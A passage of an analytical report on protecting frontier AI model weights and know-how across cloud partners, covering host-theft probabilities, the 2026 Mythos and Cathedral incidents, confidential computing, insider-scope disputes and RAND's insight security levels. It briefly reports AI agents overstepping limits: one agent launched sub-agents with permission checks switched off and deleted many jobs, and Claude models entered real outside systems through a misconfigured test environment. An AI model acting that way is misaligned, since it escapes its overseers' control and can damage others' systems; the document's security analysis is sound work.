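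A developer and its hosts give each other's staff and software some access, so a break-in at one may help an attacker at another, and adding a host can raise *p* for the existing hosts. If this raised *p* from 2 to 3 per cent, the formula for independent risks would give 36.7 per cent for three hosts over five years. Assuming independence is probably reasonable for risks from buildings and staff, but not for risks from shared software and suppliers.

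### Claude Mythos Preview in a vendor's environment

In April 2026 outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, through a company that worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic named 12 launch partners, counting itself, and gave around 40 more organisations access for defensive work.

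Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. According to a summary of that report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group located the model with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group was still using the model two weeks later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, reported that three people had gained access and that Anthropic had since revoked it.

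Nobody has reported that the weights were stolen. The group could send requests to the model and read its answers, and Anthropic could cut off this access once it knew. Anthropic found no evidence that the access had reached beyond the vendor's environment. No public evidence suggests that the vendor hosted the weights, so the incident does not show that a cloud host would lose them.

It does show that unauthorised people can gain access to a restricted model through an outside company, and that they need not be skilled attackers. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that each addition made a leak more likely. By the formula above, if 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent. Far fewer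 people at a host can reach the weights, but the same formula applies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had access, but there is no public evidence of this.

The incident also shows how failures spread along a chain of suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach at Mercor to one at LiteLLM, an AI software company. The LiteLLM breach allegedly resulted from false security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's suppliers. Because Mercor handles data for several AI companies, a problem at a supplier several steps removed could have exposed more than one developer at once.

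### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting.

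Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the weights, the code of its AI systems and customers' conversations with Claude were untouched. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had detected some of the activity through monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. This was much better than in April, when the Mythos users kept their access for at least two weeks.

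Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs customers to trust its models. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the problems were real and that connecting outside software is risky for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

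Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, "under 12 hours" understates the total effort, and the episode is modest evidence that Anthropic's systems were harder to enter than its suppliers' products. It provides little evidence about whether an attacker could have moved from the business systems to the weights, because Cathedral, unlike a spy, had good reason to stop early.

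Each additional host is a concern because it brings its own business software and vendors. RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and gives a lone professional in OC2 several weeks. If AI agents can do in hours what took skilled people weeks, a small group can mount an operation that once needed a larger one. That raises *p* for every host unless defenders improve just as quickly.

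### Confirmed thefts of weights

A non-exhaustive search of news reports in December 2026 found no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer or a cloud company hosting its models. In September, however, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that Chinese companies were copying American frontier models on a large scale through distillation, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) counts six such companies and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so having fewer hosts would do little to prevent it.

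Two older leaks involved weights that the developer had knowingly given to outsiders. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These are the closest precedents for a leak through a partner, but neither company guarded those weights as closely as developers now guard frontier models, and a large cloud company is a very different recipient from a research group.

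The lack of confirmed thefts since then is weak evidence that *p* is low. Six companies clearly held frontier weights in late 2026. Even if all six had held them for four years, which is generous given how recently Meta joined them, that would make only 24 host-years. If thefts at different hosts are independent and *p* is 2 per cent, the chance of no theft in 24 host-years is 62 per cent. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is still 29 per cent.

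Those figures rest on the assumption that every theft becomes public. Many of the national-security experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the host might not know it had happened.

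## Whether large partners guard weights better than developers could

In most of the theft calculations so far, every host had the same chance of losing the weights. If Amazon or Google guards weights much better than Anthropic or OpenAI could, moving the weights to a partner lowers the risk, and even several partners may be safer than one site run by the developer. The main reason to doubt this is that a partner's own employees and executives could take the weights.

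### The case for large partners

Large cloud companies have far more security staff than AI developers. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), or roughly 50 to 100 people if the company had one to two thousand employees at the time. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to improving its security. The gap in protection is surely smaller than the gap in staff, because Microsoft has a vast range of products to protect while Anthropic can concentrate on a few very valuable files. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own security chips, which a team of 100 can't do.

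The cloud companies also have longer experience of attacks by states. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009 and stole some of its intellectual property, and Google responded by rebuilding its internal network so that connecting to it no longer made a device trusted. Amazon runs separate clouds for secret and top-secret US government work. They host a national-security version of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A young company would need years to build something similar and get it accredited.

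Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so a site of "their own" is often a rented building where the developer's staff run the software. The landlord may be a newer and less experienced company than Amazon. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security is uneven (summarised in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

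Developers also make mistakes. rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging and automated monitoring did not cover the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access.

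Anthropic's weights did not leak in any of these incidents. The incidents are also poor evidence that partners guard weights better, because Anthropic publishes its mistakes in unusual detail, which cloud companies rarely do.

### How a host can shut out its own staff

On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in and read whatever is in memory. Amazon's Nitro, the design behind its current cloud servers, removes that login. Amazon moved storage, networking and management onto separate cards, which leaves very little of its own software on the main processor. A security chip checks the lowest-level software when the server starts and blocks unauthorised changes to it. The small control program that remains has no command line. Staff manage the server through a fixed list of logged commands, none of which reads a customer's memory. A technician can restart a server that runs Claude but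 has no command for copying the weights.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's larger AI models, adds a check by outsiders. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each server starts only software that Apple has signed. Apple leaves out remote login and debugging tools.
2. Apple publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every software version in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Researchers can inspect the software itself.
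3. Before sending a request, an iPhone asks the server to prove what it is running. The server replies with its fingerprint, signed with a key that its hardware protects. This step is called attestation.
4. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The server deletes the request after answering it.

A developer could protect weights in the same way, playing the role the phone plays. It would send the host encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. The weights would be readable only inside protected memory, and the program there would output only answers.

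Amazon's and Apple's designs differ in how well they protect against a host's executives. Amazon designs the Nitro hardware and signs its software, so the company could in principle sign a version that copies memory, although quite a few engineers would have to cooperate or fail to notice. If Apple tried this, the altered version would either appear in the public log or fail the phone's check. A developer worried about a host's executives therefore needs to do the checking itself, on hardware the host can't secretly alter.

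### What confidential inference still lacks

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for this approach that would keep both prompts and weights secret from the machine's operator, and describes how it could fail. The paper does not show that Amazon or Google hosts Claude this way.

One gap is that many AI chips lack confidential computing, which began with ordinary processors. The paper describes a workaround for these chips in which a protected program on an ordinary processor decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip. The weights must be on the AI chip for the model to run, but the chip and its connection to the processor lie outside the strongest protection.

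The other gaps are in what the protection depends on. Protected memory keeps the operator out, but a flaw in the approved program could still leak the weights. Anyone who can approve new software or release the decryption keys can bypass the protection. The hardware signs the attestation, so the developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the data centre.

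Physical access remains a serious weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing switched on, and could use them to forge attestations, including attestations for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not count such physical attacks among the threats their products protect against. The owner of a guarded data centre could install the device without the difficulty a burglar would face.

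Adoption is also incomplete. A year later, Google still listed confidential computing for OpenAI's models as a future feature.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

A public argument about insiders at partner companies began in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Claude would run in Microsoft's data centres as well as Amazon's and Google's. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that weights are no safer than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic was probably breaking its own safety policy.

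That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a level of protection called ASL-3 for models that might significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction. (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3.) Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams. The promise did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups of similar ability, or "sophisticated insiders". The policy said the risk from sophisticated insiders comes from people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic (2026) says it began excluding all such insiders on 14 May 2025 and that the previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

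Habryka's argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the promise made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres of those companies.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine.
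4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He did not think its choice was especially reckless, and was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He added, with less confidence, that Microsoft's security was generally thought to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might now be able to reach Claude.

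Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed models, including the clouds. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May update, which put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern. That answer is consistent with the first but gives much less assurance, because it means that the standard Anthropic applied everywhere did not cover this kind of theft.

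Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said that the threat was out of scope. He used "insider" in the broad sense common in security, which includes outsiders with authorised access. Habryka and the people he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps with some contractors. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

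Karnofsky disputed those numbers. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and believed more of them worked at Anthropic than outside it. But the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, and he said he didn't know why. He guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite hard to take the weights, though he wasn't confident. Habryka replied that this narrower definition no longer excluded most data-centre managers and executives, so the promise covered them again. They didn't settle the point, and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

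Habryka had the better case on the wording. A reader who sees corporate espionage teams on the list of attackers would not guess that it excludes a competitor's executives once their company hosts the model. Karnofsky's reply is stronger on the danger. His main worry about models of that time was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and a theft by Microsoft would not obviously help them, though it would give a competitor a model to study or build on.

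Another commenter defended the cloud companies' technology, using Amazon's Nitro System as an example. Nitro gives no employee a way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group had found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". The commenter argued that someone with physical access to a server cannot necessarily read the data on it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference implied that current data centres fell short.

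Both can be right, because they concern different attackers. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture and Amazon's claims about its management commands. Its finding is good evidence that Nitro protects against theft by a single operator, or by a hacker who has stolen that operator's login. It is much weaker evidence that Nitro would stop a hardware team working on the executives' orders, with time and spare servers.

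### Whether a partner would try

Karnofsky did not believe that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would generally approve of such theft. Habryka thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it. He guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

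Habryka described a hypothetical case in which Microsoft could be tempted to steal Claude. In it, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes having the best model 10 per cent more likely, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. If the second figure means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft would raise the company's expected value unless exposure would cost it more than 30 per cent of that value.

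This leaves out what the executives would lose. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the chance of Microsoft having such a team was close to zero. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. The Volkswagen case shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but not how often. A cloud company stealing weights would also be betraying the kind of customer its whole business depends on.

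No theft of this kind became public in the year that Habryka's guess covered. That barely tests the guess, since a 6 per cent risk leaves a 94 per cent chance of no attempt. The motive has probably grown since then. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentive to steal the company's weights had gone up significantly. But some partners have less motive than it seems. Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI's released models, because it already has a licence to them.

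### How Anthropic's later reports treat hosts

In its 2025 account of ASL-3, Anthropic said that partners hosting its models must have "equivalent security controls", including protection against insiders, records of access, and approval before anyone deploys a model. It also said it had considered the threat of attacks on cloud providers. It did not publish evidence that each partner met the security requirements.

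The February 2026 risk report did not resolve the argument about insiders. Anthropic kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope, with nearly the same definition as before, and did not specify whether a host's employees count as insiders. It acknowledged that stopping sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By then Anthropic had also rewritten the policy and dropped its fixed lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. Those lists had included a requirement about partners' environments.

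The report names ten security controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes stealing a file of several terabytes slow and easy to notice. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Others restrict which devices can log in, which programs can run on employees' devices and where the weights can be stored. These are sensible defences against hackers and Anthropic's own staff. None of the ten, as described, would stop a host from opening a server and reading its memory, though the public version of the report omits some details.

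In April Anthropic kept the same scope for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. According to rud.is, the company kept it again in its August report and added that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that this was no longer good enough, since Anthropic now had an internal model whose theft would be extremely bad.

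Outsiders can't check how large the remaining gap is. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) withholds details so as not to help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on the companies' own assurances that hosts are secure. The reports do show that Anthropic does not claim to be safe from a host that decides, as a company, to take the weights.

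### Microsoft's security record

The strongest evidence that large size alone doesn't make a company secure comes from Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge proof that they were logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let them use it on government accounts too.

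The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after its manual process caused an outage. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key when the board reported. The board also found that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, so its report is better evidence that security varies between hosts than that large hosts are insecure in general.

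These findings are now more than two years old, and Microsoft has since tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, begun replacing signing keys automatically, and moved them into specialised hardware. But in 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, under the supervision of American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft ended the practice for those systems. Later that year an outside researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's login system that could have let an attacker impersonate users in almost any customer's organisation. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it.

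The review board never assessed the improvements, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025. Microsoft is probably a safer host than it was in 2023, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

None of these failures involved model weights, which may sit behind stronger barriers than email. Still, the login system helps control access to almost everything else, and the escort arrangement was the kind of insider access that a developer should ask about. Anthropic runs its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on Amazon's machines but not yet on Microsoft's. This could mean that Anthropic trusts Microsoft's security less, but a shortage of suitable chips or a newer partnership would explain it equally well.

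### How many partner hosts equal one developer's site

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's own site has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year and a partner's site has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks at different sites are independent, *n* partners together have a 1 − 0.99^*n* chance of at least one theft. This equals 5 per cent when *n* = ln(0.95) / ln(0.99), or about 5.1. Five partners therefore have a combined risk of 4.9 per cent, about the same as the developer's one site, and a sixth would raise it to 5.9 per cent. When both risks are small, dividing the developer's risk by the partner's gives nearly the same number of partners.

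This assumes that all of the developer's risk disappears when the weights leave its site, but some will remain. Anthropic's engineers still need access to a model that runs at Amazon, and a spy among them or a hacker with their passwords could perhaps steal it there. If 3 of the 5 percentage points come from the developer's own people and software, and remain wherever the weights are held, one partner host brings the total to 4.0 per cent, two to 4.9 and three to 5.9. The break-even then falls from five partners to two.

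| Yearly risk at each partner | Most partner hosts that do not exceed the developer's 5%, if none of its risk remains | The same, if 3 points of its risk remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 |

The figure of 1 per cent for a partner could also be too low. If Habryka's 6 per cent is right and half of all attempts would succeed, the risk from executives alone would be about 3 per cent a year across the three companies, or 1 per cent each. That would already equal the partner's whole figure, without counting outside hackers. On Hodak's view, the risk from executives would be almost zero.

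The calculation also applies only when partners replace the developer's site, because adding a secure partner doesn't reduce the chance of theft from a site that still has the weights. With the original figures, moving the weights from the developer's site to one partner cuts the yearly risk of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Keeping them at the developer's site and adding the same partner raises the risk to just under 6 per cent, and adding five such partners raises it to 9.7 per cent.

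The hosts that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken on recently seem mostly to be additions. Neither company has announced removing its models from a less secure site in exchange. Doing so could easily reduce risk by more than an extra host adds. A developer with one site of its own and one partner would cut its yearly risk from just under 6 per cent to about 2 per cent by moving everything to two partners, or to about 5 per cent if 3 percentage points of its own risk remained after the move.

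## How know-how spreads through a licence

A frontier model falls behind as better ones come out, so obtaining its weights is less useful over time than know-how, which also helps its holder build later models. Some licences include know-how explicitly. Under others, the partner gains some by hosting the model, distilling it or having its engineers work with the developer's. If that know-how lets a partner build a frontier model it couldn't otherwise have built, the licence has added a frontier developer as well as a host.

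### RAND's three kinds of insight

In July 2026 RAND followed its work on weights with a report on know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Their definition leaves out weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Training insights* concern how a developer makes the base model. Examples are the transformer, the design behind modern language models; scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data; and better ways of cleaning data.
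- *Post-training insights* improve a base model afterwards, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer.
- *Inference insights* make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. Storing the weights at lower precision is one. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

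How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it. A training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a spy would have to copy, while a new prompt format fits into a few sentences. Competitors could see that reasoning models worked once one was on sale, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. An insight is more valuable to whoever gets it if it carries over well to other models and stays useful for longer before others find it or something better replaces it.

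Valuable insights are generally no easier to protect than others. The central idea of the transformer is so short that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call. An insight can also exist in several forms at once, such as code, internal documents and its developers' memories. For that reason, RAND did not assign particular protections to particular kinds of insight.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

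Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. Five of these depend on what people remember, say or display. For example, a hidden camera can record a diagram on a whiteboard, although it can't copy a file of several terabytes.

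The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people or systems hold a complete one. It becomes stricter at each of five insight security levels (ISLs), which match the five classes of attacker RAND uses for weight security. Each ISL also includes the protections for weights at the corresponding level.

| Level | How the organisation divides its know-how |
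|---|---|
| ISL1 | Basic security, with little or no division between teams |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codenames, separate confidentiality agreements and monitored transfers |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to approve access to the most sensitive insights |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, no remote work, and nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

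ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works, for example by limiting travel and, at ISL5, perhaps by providing living quarters on site.

The framework is based on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, a literature search and eight follow-up interviews. Twenty experts contributed to the workshop, ten in person and ten through worksheets. Most were specialists in security or espionage, and RAND lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety, so the group was better qualified to judge how secrets leak than which secrets matter. Its ratings are judgements about what attackers could do and are not based on counts of actual leaks. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Those with a background in traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about costly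 physical protection than those from intelligence agencies.

RAND studied how people obtain insights without permission, so its framework does not cover the transfer that a licence authorises. The framework still applies to the partner afterwards, because the same secret can then leak from the partner's researchers, offices or laptops.

RAND illustrates compartments with a fictional data researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At ISL3 she never sees the recipe. A colleague with access writes a summary that answers her question, and the company logs the transfer. A developer could share know-how with a partner in the same way, which would be much safer than opening its research to the partner's staff. But a partner with a contractual right to the recipe has little reason to accept a summary instead.

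### Why methods are worth more to a large partner

Weights are useful immediately, without further research. A method has to be built into a new model first, but it can then improve every model that follows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone who had obtained RLHF before its inventors published it. They could have used it to make each of their later models much more usable, though it would not have given them a working model.

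Using a training recipe takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal group that stole one could probably do little except sell it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have everything they need to use one themselves, and Apple has the engineers and the money to rent whatever chips it lacks. So a large partner, unlike most thieves, may gain more from the methods than from the weights.

Some methods also become more valuable with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude from experiments that were tiny by frontier standards, so its figures for large models are uncertain. If the pattern holds, a company with a lot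 of computing power gains more from such a method than a small laboratory does, even if both learn it at the same time.

### Research methods under contract

The most direct route is Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which may or may not have survived the April 2026 amendment. The best public evidence on how such partnerships work from the inside is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to hand over documents. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and passages to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which company wrote what.

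More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology. The documents describe access to model specifications, development methods, and processes for testing and deployment. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two might share, but the public version does not establish that it received them.

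The cloud companies' motives differed. One document described partnerships as a "bridge" until the company's own model was competitive. In another, executives agreed that it did not make sense to pay for in-house development as well as investing in their partner. The same kind of deal can therefore prepare a partner to develop its own models or give it a reason not to.

In November 2023, during the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella claimed that Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said in an interview that the FTC staff quote. He had good reason to reassure customers that week, but few partners have come closer to claiming that they had everything a frontier developer needs.

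### What weights and serving code reveal

A host can learn from a model even if its contract doesn't mention research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The sizes and arrangement of the numbers in the file show how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and whether it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word.

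Serving code reveals more about inference, including how the developer spreads the model over many chips, manages memory and groups requests together. It may also contain tricks such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large one checks them. A partner can apply most of this to its own models fairly quickly.

Neither the weights nor the serving code contains the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or a record of failed experiments. A competent engineer could reconstruct the model's architecture from them and still not know how to train it. Finetuning code provides some of the missing knowledge because it shows how the developer does post-training. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's finetuning code.

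Confidential computing would reduce this kind of learning as well as the risk of theft, because the host couldn't read or study the weights. The host would still see how many chips the model needs and how heavily customers use it, which is valuable in itself. One cloud company in the FTC documents described its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. Developers also help cloud companies design AI chips, and one participant estimated that this had made the cloud company's chips better value for money.

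### Distillation with permission

Distillation usually involves a large "teacher" model and a smaller "student" that learns from it. A developer with only the teacher's answers can train the student to produce the same words, but one that also holds the teacher's weights can see the probability *p*(*w*) that the teacher gives to every possible next word *w*. It can then adjust the student's own probabilities *q*(*w*) to minimise −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), which is lowest when the two sets match. This gives the student more information per word, because it also learns which other words the teacher gave nearly as high a probability.

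Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher.

Apple is the clearest case of a partner that distils a frontier model with permission. The Information attributes its account of the distillation to a person with direct knowledge of the deal (quoted in Gruber, 2026). The Decoder reports that the training data include Gemini's written reasoning. Written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Developers often hide it from ordinary customers to make unauthorised copying harder.

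Accounts differ on how many of Apple's five new models learned from Gemini's outputs. Apple's Amar Subramanya said four did, while *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five as distilled. AppleInsider insists that the models are entirely Apple's own. That is compatible with distillation, since a model with its own design and weights can still have learned from another model's answers.

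A company can distil a teacher model's abilities into its own model without learning how the teacher was made. Apple, for example, can use Gemini to produce a good small model for a phone, but it won't learn from this how to train the next Gemini, and it will need Google again when it wants a better teacher. Distillation therefore leaves a partner more dependent on the developer for new teacher models than sharing research methods would.

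Access to a frontier model's outputs can help a partner that wants to build large models. The FTC found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote that this could speed up its development and show it how valuable high-quality training data was. If better data explains most of the recent progress in efficiency, as Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively argues, a large supply of these outputs could help a partner more than many individual research insights.

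### Engineers who work together

Much of what a developer knows is hard to write down, such as which problems in a training run are serious and which will pass. Engineers pick this up by working beside people who have done it before. At least one of the partnerships the FTC studied let employees join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

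In another document, a cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop important intellectual property, and that by working with a developer it would more quickly learn the "art" of refining such models. A different internal document described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

Embedding a partner's engineers is close to the opposite of compartmentalisation. A visiting engineer may see a whiteboard, hear why a team dropped an idea and sit in on meetings about the next model, and no system logs any of it. If the partnership ends, the developer can ask the partner to delete the weights, but the partner's engineers will still know what they learned. Confidentiality agreements may limit how they use it.

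Know-how also spreads without a licence when people change employers. In March 2024 Microsoft made a deal with the start-up Inflection and put Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, in charge of Microsoft AI. Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept that June, and Google brought back the chief executive of Character.AI in August to help lead work on Gemini. A company that can afford such deals can hire experienced people itself, so a developer that refuses to share its engineers is more likely to delay a rich partner than to stop it.

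### What a head start is worth

The value of early access to methods depends on how quickly methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch AI, which compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. According to RAND, the estimate covers 2012 to 2023.

If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every *h* months, a partner that receives methods *L* months early can reach that performance with 2^(*L*/*h*) times less compute than a company still using the older methods. With *h* = 8 and *L* = 16, the partner needs as little as a quarter of the compute. Epoch's 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a 16-month lead could cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.2 to 9.2.

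Newer estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the falling cost of running models and found gains of around threefold a year, almost the same as RAND's figure. The more recent post in Epoch AI's newsletter puts progress at about tenfold a year once post-training is included. This is one researcher's best guess, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times, and he expects it might change from day to day. The table shows what each rate implies.

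| Yearly gain in efficiency | 3 months early | 6 months early | 16 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the newer range) | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2.5× |
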